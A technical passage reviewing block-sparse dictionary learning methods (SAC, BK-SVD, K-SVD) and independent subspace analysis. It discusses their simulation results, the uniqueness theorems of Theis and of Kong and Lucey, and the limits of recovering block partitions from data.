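At $k=2$ the codes can contain many mistakes before an unrelated pair ranks above a true one. The margin shrinks as $k$ grows, but with correct codes it would still be large at $k=6$. Rosenblum and colleagues attribute the failure to incorrect codes, because OMP no longer finds the sparsest code when it has to select so many atoms. They put the number at 12, but six blocks of three atoms make 18, and the data have only 30 dimensions.

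SAC's own objective gave no warning, because it reached its lowest possible value at $k=6$ even though the partition was wrong. The six-atom example can reproduce this with $k=2$ and $s=2$. Take the data points (2, 1, 2, −1) and (1, 2, −1, 2), both made from blocks 1 and 2. OMP may select four atoms for each, and it finds these codes:

- (0.5, 1, 0, −1, 2.5, 0) for the point (2, 1, 2, −1)
- (1, 0.5, −1, 0, 0, 2.5) for the point (1, 2, −1, 2)

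Both codes reconstruct the data with zero error, but they use atoms from block 3, which played no part in generating the data. SAC merges atoms 1 and 2, which both codes use, and then pairs 4 with 5 and 3 with 6. Each code uses two of these blocks, the minimum for four atoms in blocks of two, so the objective is 4. The true partition would score 6, because each code uses atoms from all three true blocks. SAC has therefore minimised its objective but got two of the three blocks wrong.

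So the partition can be wrong even when the error and block sparsity are both low. SAC can only find the grouping that fits the codes it is given, and a better clustering algorithm would have found the same grouping here.

### BK-SVD with the true partition

Rosenblum and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, giving BK-SVD the true partition and having it learn the atoms. Each block of the starting dictionary was a random mixture of two true blocks. BK-SVD's block update did better than updating one atom at a time.

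Neither version recovered many blocks, however. With two active blocks, the plotted recovery rates stay below about 14% after 250 iterations, and the error stays above 20% of the data's size even without noise.

A partition carries little information when the atoms are unknown, so this result is compatible with the 93% for the method that also has to learn the partition. Knowing that atoms 1, 2 and 3 form a block reveals only that there is a block of three, since any three atoms could take those places. Every division of the 60 atoms into triples allows the same lowest error. The starting dictionary limits BK-SVD here because its blocks mix several true subspaces, and the codes and refits reinforce the mixtures.

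### Learning both from the data

In the main experiment, the alternating method received only the data and the correct values of $k$, $s$ and the number of atoms, and it reached 93% without noise. Rosenblum and colleagues compared it with BK-SVD under a fixed partition, which consistently failed to recover the blocks and had a much higher error. The fixed partition allows the same lowest error, so SAC must help by improving the search. Regrouping lets atoms that have moved towards the same true subspace join one block, whereas under a fixed partition they stay in separate blocks and BK-SVD has to change the atoms instead.

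K-SVD also failed to recover the dictionary, even without noise, and its reconstruction error was higher than the alternating method's. It was allowed eight coefficients per data point, while a code with two active blocks of three atoms has at most six, so K-SVD could have used any solution available to the alternating method. Its higher error therefore means it stopped at a poor solution. The comparison is good evidence that grouping helps the search, but a lower error than K-SVD's would not by itself show that a data set contains blocks.

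The advantage over K-SVD held for up to three active blocks and disappeared at four. Rosenblum and colleagues do not explain why. With the true dictionary, SAC alone still found the partition at $k=4$ and $k=5$, so the overlap counts are informative enough when the atoms are correct. The likely cause is inaccurate atoms combined with codes that use many atoms. At $k=4$, OMP selects 12 atoms in 30 dimensions, and 12 atoms can fit much of a data point even if they are the wrong ones. The codes then contain more false overlaps, so SAC finds worse blocks.

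### Why K-SVD beats the truth in heavy noise

At 10 dB and below, K-SVD had a lower error than the alternating method. To find out whether the learning had failed, Rosenblum and colleagues compared both methods with an oracle that is given the true dictionary and partition and uses BOMP to find only the codes. The alternating method came close to the oracle at all noise levels, and K-SVD also had a lower error than the oracle at 10 dB and below. They conclude that the block structure is no longer present in such noisy data, so block-sparse coding is not justified.

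That conclusion is too strong, because the error is measured against the noisy data, so a method can lower it by fitting noise. K-SVD has far more freedom to do this than the oracle, since it can choose from about 2.6 billion sets of eight atoms, while the oracle can choose from 190 pairs of blocks. At 10 dB, noise makes up one eleventh of the energy in the data. The correct two blocks span 6 of the 30 dimensions and absorb only a fifth of the noise, which leaves an error of about 0.27 even with a perfect dictionary. Eight atoms absorb more noise than the six in two blocks, and K-SVD can pick the eight that match the noise best.

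Results from Seghouane and colleagues support this reading. In their synthetic tests, BK-SVD with a known partition had a lower error than K-SVD at −10, −5 and 0 dB, for every number of active blocks from two to five. With two active blocks, the error was 2.316 for BK-SVD and 2.691 for K-SVD at −10 dB, and 0.913 and 0.940 at 0 dB. These errors were presumably measured against the noise-free signals, because a least-squares fit to noisy data cannot have an error above 1, which is the error of an all-zero reconstruction. If so, blocks still help in heavy noise, although at −10 dB both methods do worse than an all-zero reconstruction.

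### Smaller samples and other similarity measures

Five thousand data points is a lot for 20 blocks. Eksioglu tested grouping with only 50, 100 or 200 points. The dictionaries were known, and each had 90 atoms in 80 dimensions, divided into 30 blocks of three. Each point had four, six or eight active blocks, and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −10 to 20 dB. With 50 points and four active blocks per point, each block is active in fewer than seven points on average.

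SAC, inner-product similarity and Hamming similarity all found every block above a certain signal-to-noise ratio. In noisier data, the two similarity measures, which average over pairs of atoms, outperformed SAC. Taking the maximum or minimum over pairs was slightly worse than the average. SAC probably does worse in noisy data because its combined row for a block keeps every false activation that noise produces, so large blocks appear to overlap with unrelated atoms, while averaging reduces the effect of these errors.

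The success at eight active blocks is consistent with SAC's failure at six in the earlier simulations, because eight blocks of three contain 24 atoms in 80 dimensions (30%), while the six blocks contained 18 atoms in 30 dimensions (60%). The dictionary here also has only slightly more atoms than dimensions, which makes the codes easier to find.

These percentages are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Kumar and Sinha count a block as recovered only if its list of atom numbers matches the true one exactly, which works for a fixed dictionary but has no meaning when the atoms are learned too. Eksioglu (2013) learned the dictionary and blocks together in *Dictionary Learning for Block-Sparse Signals* and counted identified atoms. The plotted rates are still roughly 20% or below after 50 iterations, both for this method and K-SVD. The atom rate is a poor measure of block recovery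 because the choice of atoms inside a block is arbitrary.

### Tests on images

Real data has no true partition to compare against, so the tests measure reconstruction or performance on a task. In the journal version, Rosenblum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 75 atoms on 1,800 patches of 5 × 5 pixels from one image and used them to reconstruct another. The alternating method had a lower error than K-SVD over 50 trials and converged faster.

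They also trained dictionaries of 96 atoms on 2,300 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, for use in increasing image resolution. Here every method could use six atoms per patch:

| Method | Training error |
|---|---|
| Alternating method | 0.0329 |
| K-SVD | 0.0363 |
| BK-SVD with a fixed partition | 0.0384 |

Learning the partition lowered the error by 9% relative to K-SVD, while imposing one raised it by 6%. The alternating method also gave the smallest errors in reconstructing patches of a new image from 16 measurements instead of 64 pixels. These results suggest that regrouping helps on images, but as in the simulations, K-SVD could have matched the training error with a better search.

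Other image tests show that even an imposed partition can improve reconstruction. Seghouane and colleagues compared K-SVD with BK-SVD on seven standard images, using blocks fixed in advance rather than learned from the images. With two active blocks, BK-SVD had the lower error on five of the images, and with three it had the lower error on all seven. Better reconstruction therefore does not show that a partition reflects the data.

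Silva and colleagues used SAC to fill in missing pixels, with one active block per 8 × 8 patch and a dictionary of 256 atoms. Given half the pixels of the standard test image Barbara, they reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of image quality, where higher is better) of 27.7 dB with blocks of up to four atoms and 27.9 dB with blocks of up to eight. Patches with similar texture tended to share a block, and atoms looked more alike within blocks than between them. This is some evidence that the blocks correspond to image properties, although the researchers judged this by eye.

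They also replaced the image with an approximation that fits the model exactly. Reconstruction then succeeded reliably only if more than about 40% of the pixels were available. They knew the subspaces in this test and could have measured how many the method recovered, but they scored only the pixels.

Li applied the alternating method to source separation, the task of recovering original images from several mixtures of them. The dictionaries had 256 atoms, with blocks of up to three atoms and two active blocks per patch. Below about 13 dB, the separated images were no closer to the originals than with K-SVD, but above that level they were. The alternating method took 389 seconds, compared with 238 for K-SVD and 4 for a method with a fixed dictionary. Li could check the separated images against the originals, but could not check the learned blocks because the true blocks were unknown.

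### How the simulated blocks differ from real ones

The simulations with known blocks favour the method. All blocks have the same size, and the user supplies that size and the correct numbers of atoms and active blocks. The subspaces are also easy to tell apart, because two random three-dimensional subspaces in 30 dimensions are typically at a distance of about 0.95. Real data may contain subspaces that nearly coincide in some directions, and greedy coding then confuses them more often.

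Recovery also depends on how evenly the blocks are used. In the simulations, every block appears in about 500 of the 5,000 data points. A block that appeared in only five would have a distance error about ten times as large at the same noise level, and reducing the error to its original size would require noise with a hundredth of the energy. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how often the rarest blocks appear.

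The most favourable assumption is that blocks are chosen independently, because this keeps the overlap between different blocks low. If two blocks of three atoms each always occur together, their six atoms have identical usage patterns, and SAC can only divide them into two arbitrary triples. Each data point that uses these atoms still uses two blocks and is still reconstructed exactly, so the mistake would not show up in the error or the block sparsity.

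## When do independent groups determine their own partition?

Many partitions can fit the same data equally well. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) removes this ambiguity by assuming that the contributions of different blocks are statistically independent, so knowing one does not help predict the others. If there are also no more atoms than dimensions, the data determine the partition, including the number of blocks and their sizes.

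In ISA, the data are samples of a random vector $X$ with $N$ coordinates, and

$$X=AS,\qquad S=(S_1,\dots,S_r)$$

where $A$ is an invertible $N\times N$ matrix. Its columns are the atoms. Coordinates in the same group $S_i$ may depend on each other, but the groups are jointly independent. The task is to find a matrix $W$ for which $WX$ consists of such groups. If every group has a single coordinate, this is independent component analysis (ICA), which can separate several speakers recorded by several microphones.

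### From fixed sizes to learned clusters

Theis recounts the model's development in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*. Cardoso proposed groups of several coordinates in 1998 on geometrical grounds, without proving that the groups are unique. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) gave all groups the same size and explicitly modelled the dependence within them, which made estimation more efficient. Theis proved in 2004 that groups of the same known size are unique under mild conditions.

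Bach and Jordan (2003), in *Beyond Independent Components*, let the data choose the groups. They treat the coordinates of $s=WX$ as the nodes of a graph and join dependent coordinates by edges. The edges may not form a cycle, so the graph is a collection of separate trees, and each tree is a cluster. Their companion paper in French, Bach and Jordan, in *Analyse en Composantes Indépendantes et Réseaux Bayésiens*, gives the quantity to minimise over the matrix $W$ and the edges $T$:

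$$J(W,T)=I(s_1,\dots,s_N)-\sum_{(u,v)\in T}I(s_u,s_v)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero if the variables are independent and positive otherwise. Without edges, $J$ is the usual ICA objective. Each edge subtracts the dependence between the two coordinates it joins, and a penalty on the number of edges keeps the graph from joining all the coordinates.

For a fixed $W$, a greedy algorithm is guaranteed to find the best graph. It repeatedly adds the edge with the largest mutual information that does not close a cycle, and stops when the gain no longer exceeds the penalty. Greedy merging in SAC has no such guarantee. Bach and Jordan alternate this graph search with gradient steps on $W$, and the combined procedure can still end in a local minimum.

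On simulated data with known clusters and eight coordinates, the ICA algorithms JADE and FastICA had errors of 2.4 and 2.5, on a scale from 0 (perfect separation) to 8. The best versions of the tree method had an error of 0.9, so the grouping helped considerably. Bach and Jordan also note that non-Gaussian sources guarantee uniqueness in ICA but not always in their model.

### Irreducible components

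Independence between groups does not determine the partition by itself. If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are independent, then the merged group $(S_1,S_2)$ is also independent of $S_3$, and a single group containing all coordinates satisfies the requirement trivially. Hyvärinen and Hoyer avoid this ambiguity by fixing the group size. Theis instead requires that no group can be split further into independent groups.

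He calls $Y$ an independent component of $X$ if an invertible linear map turns $X$ into $(Y,Z)$ with $Y$ and $Z$ independent. A random vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. An ISA of $X$ is an invertible matrix $W$ for which $WX$ consists of independent, irreducible groups.

Theis's theorem applies to any random vector with finite covariance. Such a vector has an ISA, and the ISA is unique except for three changes:

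- reordering groups of the same dimension
- changing the basis inside a group by an invertible matrix
- changing the basis inside the Gaussian part, which pools all Gaussian components into one subspace

A decomposition into groups that cannot be split further exists because one can start from $X$ and keep splitting off independent components until none can be split, which takes at most $N-1$ splits. By the theorem, every sequence of splits leads to the same subspaces.

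Irreducibility can therefore replace a known group size. Unlike SAC, ISA has no cap on block size and looks for the finest partition into independent groups, whatever their sizes. Fixing the size would restrict which data the theory covers. ICA, for example, fixes every group size at 1. If the true groups have sizes 1 and 2, no matrix produces three independent coordinates, and the result of ICA depends on the algorithm. Theis ran three ICA algorithms 100 times on such a mixture, and none recovered the mixing matrix in any run.

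Gutch and Theis sketched a proof for groups of arbitrary sizes in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007), illustrated it on a toy example and extended the model to extracting single subspaces. In 2012 they published a proof for every random vector with finite covariance and an algorithm based on that proof.

### Why there is only one decomposition

The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random vector $S_i$ is the expected value of $e^{\mathrm{i}\,t\cdot S_i}$ as a function of $t$. It determines the distribution of $S_i$. For independent vectors, the characteristic functions multiply, so their logarithms add.

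Suppose that $S$ and $S'=BS$ are both decompositions of the same data into irreducible groups. Let $B_{ji}$ be the part of $B$ that maps group $S_i$ into group $S'_j$, and let $H_i(t_i)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the logarithm for $S_i$. Because $S'_j$ and $S'_l$ are independent, the mixed second derivatives between them vanish:

$$\sum_i B_{ji}\,H_i(t_i)\,B_{li}^\top=0\qquad\text{for } j\neq l$$

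Since $B$ is invertible, we can vary each $t_i$ while holding the others fixed. The sum can stay at zero only if every term is constant.

If $S_i$ is Gaussian, $H_i$ is constant anyway, and the equation hardly restricts how $B$ mixes it with other Gaussian groups. This is the source of the exception for Gaussian components. Now suppose that $S_i$ has no Gaussian component and contributes to both $S'_j$ and $S'_l$. A constant term means that the directions of $S_i$ that go into $S'_j$ and those that go into $S'_l$ share no dependence beyond correlation. There are two cases:

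- If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared direction must be Gaussian and independent of the rest of $S_i$, which we have excluded.
- If they do not overlap, a count of dimensions shows that the correlation is zero as well. The group $S_i$ then splits into independent parts, which contradicts irreducibility.

Each old group therefore goes into exactly one new group. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that each new group comes from exactly one old group, so the two decompositions have the same subspaces.

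In his own sketch, Theis instead sorts the groups by dimension and shows that any irreducible independent component must equal one of the original groups up to a change of basis. A complete proof must also handle points where a characteristic function is zero and so has no logarithm. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller do this in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (2011) for the split into a Gaussian and a non-Gaussian part, using the logarithm only locally.

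They also show that the split is unique exactly when the non-Gaussian part has the smallest possible dimension. For example, with one non-Gaussian coordinate $U$ and two independent Gaussian coordinates $G_1$ and $G_2$, a two-dimensional signal subspace could contain $U$ together with $G_1$, $G_2$, or any mixture of them, but a one-dimensional signal subspace has to be the line spanned by $U$.

Groups inside the Gaussian part can be separated only with additional information, such as several linked data sets (for example, recordings of one scene with different devices). Lahat and Jutten (2019), in *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, prove that the links can make Gaussian groups identifiable even though no single data set would be enough. In their model, identifiability can still fail, but only for pairs of groups with the same dimension, and irreducibility is again the central condition.

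### A circle that is sometimes switched off

A feature that is usually absent, and otherwise lies somewhere on a circle, illustrates what an irreducible group looks like. Let $g$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, let the angle $\varphi$ be uniform and independent of $g$, and set

$$z=(z_1,z_2)=g\,(\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi)$$

The two coordinates are uncorrelated because the average of $\cos\varphi\sin\varphi$ is zero. They are still dependent. Each sometimes exceeds 0.8 in absolute value, but they cannot both do so at once because the point would lie outside the circle.

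No change of basis removes the dependence. Independent coordinates must be uncorrelated, and the covariance of $z$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the new axes would have to be perpendicular. But rotating or reflecting the axes leaves the distribution of $z$ unchanged, so the coordinates along any other perpendicular pair are just as dependent. The switched circle is therefore irreducible for every $p>0$.

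A method has to measure this dependence in some way, and a common choice is the covariance of the squared coordinates. The average of $\cos^2\varphi\sin^2\varphi$ is 1/8 and the average of $\cos^2\varphi$ is 1/2, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1^2,z_2^2)=\frac p8-\left(\frac p2\right)^2=\frac p8-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Two effects compete here. Both squares are zero when the feature is off and usually positive when it is on, which makes the covariance positive. When the feature is on, the squares sum to one, so a larger value of one means a smaller value of the other. For rare features the first effect is stronger, for frequent ones the second, and at $p=1/2$ they cancel:

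| $p$ | Covariance of squares | Same, after scaling to unit variance | Excess co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 4.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.090 | −0.44 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.50 | 0 |

The last column is the probability $p$ that both coordinates are nonzero, minus $p^2$, its value under independence. SAC uses this difference, which is greatest at $p=1/2$, where the squares show no dependence. For a feature that is always on, the squares show the dependence but co-activation does not.

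The case $p=1/2$ is a problem for every method based on fourth-order statistics. Fourth-order cumulants measure how the fourth moments differ from those of a Gaussian with the same covariance. For the switched circle, they are all multiples of $p/8-p^2/4$, so they vanish at $p=1/2$ and the block looks Gaussian to these methods. The theorem still guarantees that the plane is unique, but finding it requires moments above fourth order or a general measure of dependence.

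Seven equally likely and equally spaced points, an idealised version of the weekday circle, have the same moments as a continuous circle up to order six. Fourth-order methods therefore treat the two identically.

### Joint block diagonalisation

Theis turned the theorem into an algorithm by extending JADE. For every pair of measured coordinates $i$ and $j$, one arranges fourth-order cumulants in a matrix $C_{ij}$, whose entry in row $k$ and column $l$ is the cumulant of $X_i$, $X_j$, $X_k$ and $X_l$. A cumulant that involves two independent groups is zero. In the right coordinates, all these matrices are therefore block diagonal, with the same blocks in the same places. The algorithm looks for those coordinates:

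1. Whiten the data, that is, apply a linear map that makes the covariance the identity matrix. Only an orthogonal matrix $Q$ then remains unknown.
2. Compute the matrices $C_{ij}$.
3. Find the $Q$ that makes all matrices $Q^\top C_{ij}Q$ as nearly diagonal as possible, by rotating two coordinates at a time.
4. Average the rotated matrices and set every entry below a threshold $\theta$ to zero.
5. Reorder the coordinates so that the remaining nonzero entries form blocks along the diagonal.

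Step 3 aims for a diagonal although the goal is blocks, because the block sizes are unknown at that point. Theis justifies this by starting from a solution that is block diagonal and as diagonal as possible inside each block. Suppose that coordinates $i$ and $j$ belong to different blocks and have diagonal entries $a$ and $b$ in one of the matrices. Rotating them by an angle with sine $\varepsilon$ changes the sum of squared diagonal entries by

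$$-2(a-b)^2\,\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon^2)$$

This is never positive, so no rotation of two coordinates from different blocks makes the matrices more diagonal. Theis prints $a^2+b^2$ instead of $(a-b)^2$ in the leading term, which does not affect this conclusion. With the correct term, the rotation does not make the matrices less diagonal if $a=b$ in every matrix. The argument applies only near a good solution, and diagonalisation may have other local optima.

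The partition appears only in steps 4 and 5. In principle, it is the partition with the most blocks for which all entries outside the blocks are zero. Sampling errors make every entry nonzero, so the exact rule would always return a single block of size $N$. The threshold $\theta$ is meant to prevent this. After thresholding, two coordinates belong to the same block if a chain of nonzero entries connects them. A single entry that should be zero but survives thresholding can therefore merge two blocks. A block of two coordinates also splits if its only off-diagonal entry falls below $\theta$.

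Theis tested the block diagonalisation on 100 matrices of size 40 × 40 with blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. He rotated all of them by the same random orthogonal matrix and added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. With $\theta=0.1$, the algorithm recovered all ten block sizes and recovered the subspaces up to order and basis.

The formula for step 4 averages the matrices with their signs, but the test cannot have worked that way. The entries inside a block have random signs, so their average over 100 matrices would typically be about 0.04, below the threshold $\theta=0.1$. Averages of absolute values would be about 0.3 inside the blocks and 0.07 outside them, and the threshold separates these well. An implementation should therefore average absolute values.

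These matrices had blocks by construction. Theis also tested the algorithm on data, where it recovered the partition less accurately. He mixed sources of dimensions 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, drew 10,000 samples and set $\theta=0.015$. The algorithm found correct coordinates but returned blocks of sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, splitting one of the two-dimensional sources. Theis found the method quite sensitive to $\theta$. In an easier test with five dimensions, two of them Gaussian, it separated the Gaussian part from the rest almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs with 100,000 samples each.

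The circle shows why a good value of $\theta$ is hard to guess. In whitened data, the cumulant that links its two coordinates is $c=1/(2p)-1$, the third column of the table above. If the algorithm uses all $N^2$ matrices $C_{ij}$, this cumulant appears in the relevant position in only two of them, so the average is $2c/N^2$. A circle that is always on has $c=-0.5$, so the average has size 0.01 in ten dimensions. The threshold of 0.015 would split the circle, even with unlimited data. In 20 dimensions the average would be four times smaller.

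In the related problem of finding the dimension of the non-Gaussian part, Theis and colleagues set the threshold by running their algorithm many times on purely Gaussian data and taking the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue. In 100 runs on each of seven kinds of mixture, the estimated dimension was correct in 99% of the runs and off by one in the rest. A threshold for blocks could be set in a similar way. Shuffling each separated coordinate independently across the data points destroys all dependence between coordinates, so the largest remaining entries show how large an entry can be by chance.

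### Ordinary ICA followed by grouping

Step 3 above is the ordinary JADE algorithm for ICA, so Theis's method is ICA followed by grouping. Cardoso had already observed that this often works. The conjecture that it works in general is called the ISA separation principle.

Mutual information shows what the shortcut leaves out. Let $y=WX$ have the groups $y^1,\dots,y^r$. The dependence between the groups equals the dependence among all coordinates minus the dependence inside the groups:

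$$I(y^1,\dots,y^r)=I(y_1,\dots,y_N)-\sum_m I(\text{coordinates of } y^m)$$

ICA minimises the first term on the right, and grouping then maximises the sum without changing the coordinates. Another $W$ could increase the first term but increase the sum by more, and the two-step method would not find it.

Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, found a condition under which the true coordinates do minimise the first term. For whitened data, this term equals the sum of the entropies of the coordinates, up to a constant. Write $h$ for entropy, and let $u_1,\dots,u_d$ be the coordinates of one group. The condition is that for all weights with $\sum_i w_i^2=1$,

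$$h\Big(\sum_i w_iu_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i^2\,h(u_i)$$

Independent variables with densities always satisfy this inequality, and the condition extends it to the dependent coordinates inside a group. Any candidate coordinate is a weighted sum $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}s_j$ of the true ones. Applying the inequality first between groups and then inside each group gives $h(y_i)\ge\sum_jW_{ij}^2h(s_j)$. Since $W$ is orthogonal, the squares in each of its columns sum to one, and adding up over $i$ gives

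$$\sum_i h(y_i)\ \ge\ \sum_j h(s_j)$$

So no other coordinates have a lower total entropy than the true ones, even if the groups have different dimensions. Szabó and colleagues show that several kinds of source satisfy the condition, possibly after a rotation inside the group:

- sources whose density is constant on ellipsoids
- two-dimensional sources whose density does not change under a quarter turn
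- two-dimensional sources with weak dependence in a sense defined by Takano

In the elliptical case, all directions have the same entropy after whitening, so the inequality holds with equality. If the distribution is unchanged by a quarter turn, the direction perpendicular to one of lowest entropy has the same entropy, and the two form a suitable basis. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz) gives another version of the theorem, which extends the result for spherical sources to complex-valued data.

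The assumptions about Gaussians are still needed alongside these conditions. A Gaussian source is elliptical and satisfies the inequality, but if all sources are Gaussian, every rotation has the same total entropy, so ICA does not favor the true coordinates. The theorem shows that the true coordinates are among the minima, but it does not rule out other minima.

The theorem also requires continuous variables. A coordinate of the switched circle is exactly zero with probability $1-p$, so it has no density. Adding a little noise of equal strength in all directions gives it a density and preserves the circular symmetry, so the theorem then applies. Seven weekdays on a circle have neither elliptical nor quarter-turn symmetry, even with added noise, so neither condition covers them.

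The principle remains unproved for general sources. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2012), in *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences*, call it a conjecture that has been proved for some types of distribution, although the best ISA methods of the time relied on it. Results are mixed in practice. In Theis's 100 runs with groups of sizes 1 and 2, the algorithms JADE and Extended Infomax found the right subspaces up to the order of the coordinates. Szabó and colleagues report that ICA with grouping sometimes gives better subspaces than more elaborate ISA methods, but Lahat and Jutten cite results in which methods that treat each group as a whole were more accurate.

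When the group sizes are unknown, the grouping step becomes a clustering problem. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues estimate the mutual information between each pair of ICA coordinates and use it as an edge weight in a graph. A graph-cutting algorithm then looks for clusters with strong edges inside and weak edges between them. They tested this on ten hidden sources of two to five dimensions each, totaling 30 dimensions, after removing dependence over time. With 30,000 samples, plots show that the method recovered the sources up to a change of basis.

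They also applied the method to 4,800 computer-generated images of faces, reduced to 60 dimensions, and set the number of groups to four. The groups corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the profile and the eyes. Because the researchers chose the number, this test shows that the groups are plausible, but not that the data contain four.

Comparing coordinates two at a time can miss a group entirely, as Póczos and colleagues acknowledge. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and consider the vector $(a,b,ab)$. Any two of its coordinates are independent, but together they determine the third. The vector is irreducible because its four equally likely values are the corners of a tetrahedron, which do not lie in a plane. If the vector split into independent parts, these values would be the combinations of two values of one part with two of the other,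 and four such points do lie in a plane.

In these coordinates, every pairwise mutual information is zero, so the graph has no edges and the method finds three separate components. Bach and Jordan's trees would have no edges either. Joint block diagonalisation would also fail because the fourth-order cumulants between different coordinates are zero, although the third-order cumulant of $a$, $b$ and $ab$ is 1. ISA therefore has to require joint independence between groups. Theis's definition mentions only pairwise independence, which would let the three coordinates count as separate groups.

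### More blocks than dimensions

The matrix $W$ turns $N$ measured coordinates into $N$ source coordinates, so the block sizes in ISA always add up to $N$. An overcomplete dictionary has more than $N$ atoms, which violates the assumption that $A$ is invertible. The theorem still applies to the data, because it holds for every random vector with finite covariance, but the blocks that are unique under the theorem may differ from those of the dictionary.

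Suppose each of the three blocks in the six-atom example contributes an independent switched circle with $p=0.1$. If the data split into two independent parts, the fourth-order cumulant would be zero for any direction $u$ from one part and any direction $v$ from the other. That cumulant is a sum of three nonnegative terms, one per block, so it is zero only if each block is perpendicular to at least one of $u$ and $v$.

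This must hold for every block and all choices of $u$ and $v$, so each of the three blocks is perpendicular to one whole part. Two blocks must then be perpendicular to the same part. But any two of these blocks span all four dimensions, so only zero is perpendicular to both. The data are therefore irreducible, and the correct ISA is a single four-dimensional block. Even with unlimited data and a perfect algorithm, ISA would not reveal the three planes.

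*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) covers mixing matrices of any shape, including non-square ones, but assumes that all sources are one-dimensional, independent and not constant. Even under these assumptions, one first has to remove zero columns and merge proportional ones, because both allow different descriptions of the same data. The theorem does not directly apply to the atoms of a block, because their coefficients are dependent.

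*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) allows nonlinear mixing and irreducible groups of various sizes. It requires an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, that changes the distribution of the sources. It also requires at least as many measured variables as sources, whereas results based on block sparsity instead of independence can cover overcomplete dictionaries.

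### Blocks that are almost independent

Exact independence is rare in practice. Lahat and Jutten write that real data will at best approximately satisfy the requirements of their model. Even the simulated data of Rosenblum and colleagues violate independence. Exactly two of their 20 blocks are active in each data point, so two given blocks are active together with probability 1/190. If the blocks were independent and each active a tenth of the time, this probability would be 1/100.

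Even a small violation of independence can change the ISA partition abruptly. For example, suppose two circles lie in separate planes and each is active in 10% of the data points. If they are independent, they occur together in 1% of the points, and the ISA has two blocks of two coordinates. If they occur together in 1.1%, all four coordinates form one irreducible block, even if the positions on the two circles are unrelated. In text, dates often contain both a weekday and a month, so weekday and month features would not be independent. An exact ISA would merge them, along with any other features linked to them by a chain of dependences, and could end up with a single block.

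The partition that a method finds also depends on the amount of data. The difference between 1% and 1.1% exceeds two standard errors only after about 40,000 data points. A method that merges all groups with statistically significant dependence would therefore find two blocks in a small sample and one in a large sample from the same source. To keep the two circles in separate blocks in large samples, the user has to set a threshold for how much dependence to ignore.

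Another option is to weaken the independence assumption, but this can remove the information that defines a block. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that for one-dimensional components, pairwise mean independence can replace full independence, and that nothing weaker can. Two variables are mean independent if the value of one does not change the expected value of the other. In simulations, assuming only mean independence gave more stable results, and enforcing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse.

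The two coordinates of the switched circle are mean independent along every pair of perpendicular axes, because for any value of one coordinate, positive and negative values of the other are equally likely. Assuming only pairwise mean independence would therefore allow treating them as two separate components, and could not identify any particular pair of axes. The only evidence that the coordinates of such a block belong together is the dependence that mean independence still allows.

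## What does block sparsity alone determine?

Block sparsity can identify the three planes of the six-atom example, which independent subspace analysis cannot find because the dictionary has more atoms than the data have dimensions. If each data point uses few blocks, and the blocks occur in enough combinations and positions, the data determine the blocks without any assumption of independence. However, the available theorems assume either that all blocks share one known size or that each data point uses only one block.

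### The theorem for blocks of equal size

Kong and Lucey allow several blocks to be active at once. Let the dictionary $D$ have $G$ blocks of $s$ atoms each. Their theorem compares $D$ with a rival dictionary $D'$ under three assumptions:

1. Under $D$, two different codes with at most $k$ active blocks never produce the same data point.
2. The rival also has $G$ blocks of $s$ atoms.
3. For every code of $D$ with at most $k$ active blocks, the rival has a code with at most $k$ active blocks that produces the same data point.

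The blocks of the two dictionaries then match:

$$D_j=D'_{\pi(j)}M_j\quad\text{for every block } j$$

Here $\pi$ reorders the blocks, and each $M_j$ is an invertible $s\times s$ matrix. The rival therefore contains the same subspaces.

Kong and Lucey state the first assumption as a block restricted isometry property. Some $\delta<1$ must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|\theta\|_2^2\le\|D\theta\|_2^2\le(1+\delta)\|\theta\|_2^2$$

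for every code $\theta$ with at most $2k$ active blocks. By the left inequality, no nonzero code of this kind produces zero. The difference between two codes with $k$ active blocks has at most $2k$, so two different codes cannot produce the same point. Rescaling $D$ can always satisfy the right inequality. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that nothing weaker is enough even for a known dictionary, whose blocks may differ in size. The active blocks and their contributions are unique for every data point exactly when no nonzero code with up to $2k$ active blocks produces zero.

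The atoms of any $2k$ blocks must be linearly independent, which requires $2ks\le N$ and so limits how many blocks may be active. The six-atom example meets the condition for $k=1$, since any two of its planes together span all four dimensions. It fails for $k=2$, where all 15 pairings fit the data. In the simulations by Rosenblum and colleagues, with blocks of three in 30 dimensions, the limit is five active blocks. SAC also failed at six, but ambiguity does not explain this. Two disjoint sets of six blocks each span 18 dimensions, and their spans typically intersect in only six, so almost every data point still has a unique code.

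The theorem assumes that the number of blocks, their common size and the value of $k$ are known, but not which atoms belong together. The rival dictionary can have any grouping of atoms, and can even be $D$ itself with a different partition, so the theorem rules out regrouping the correct atoms.

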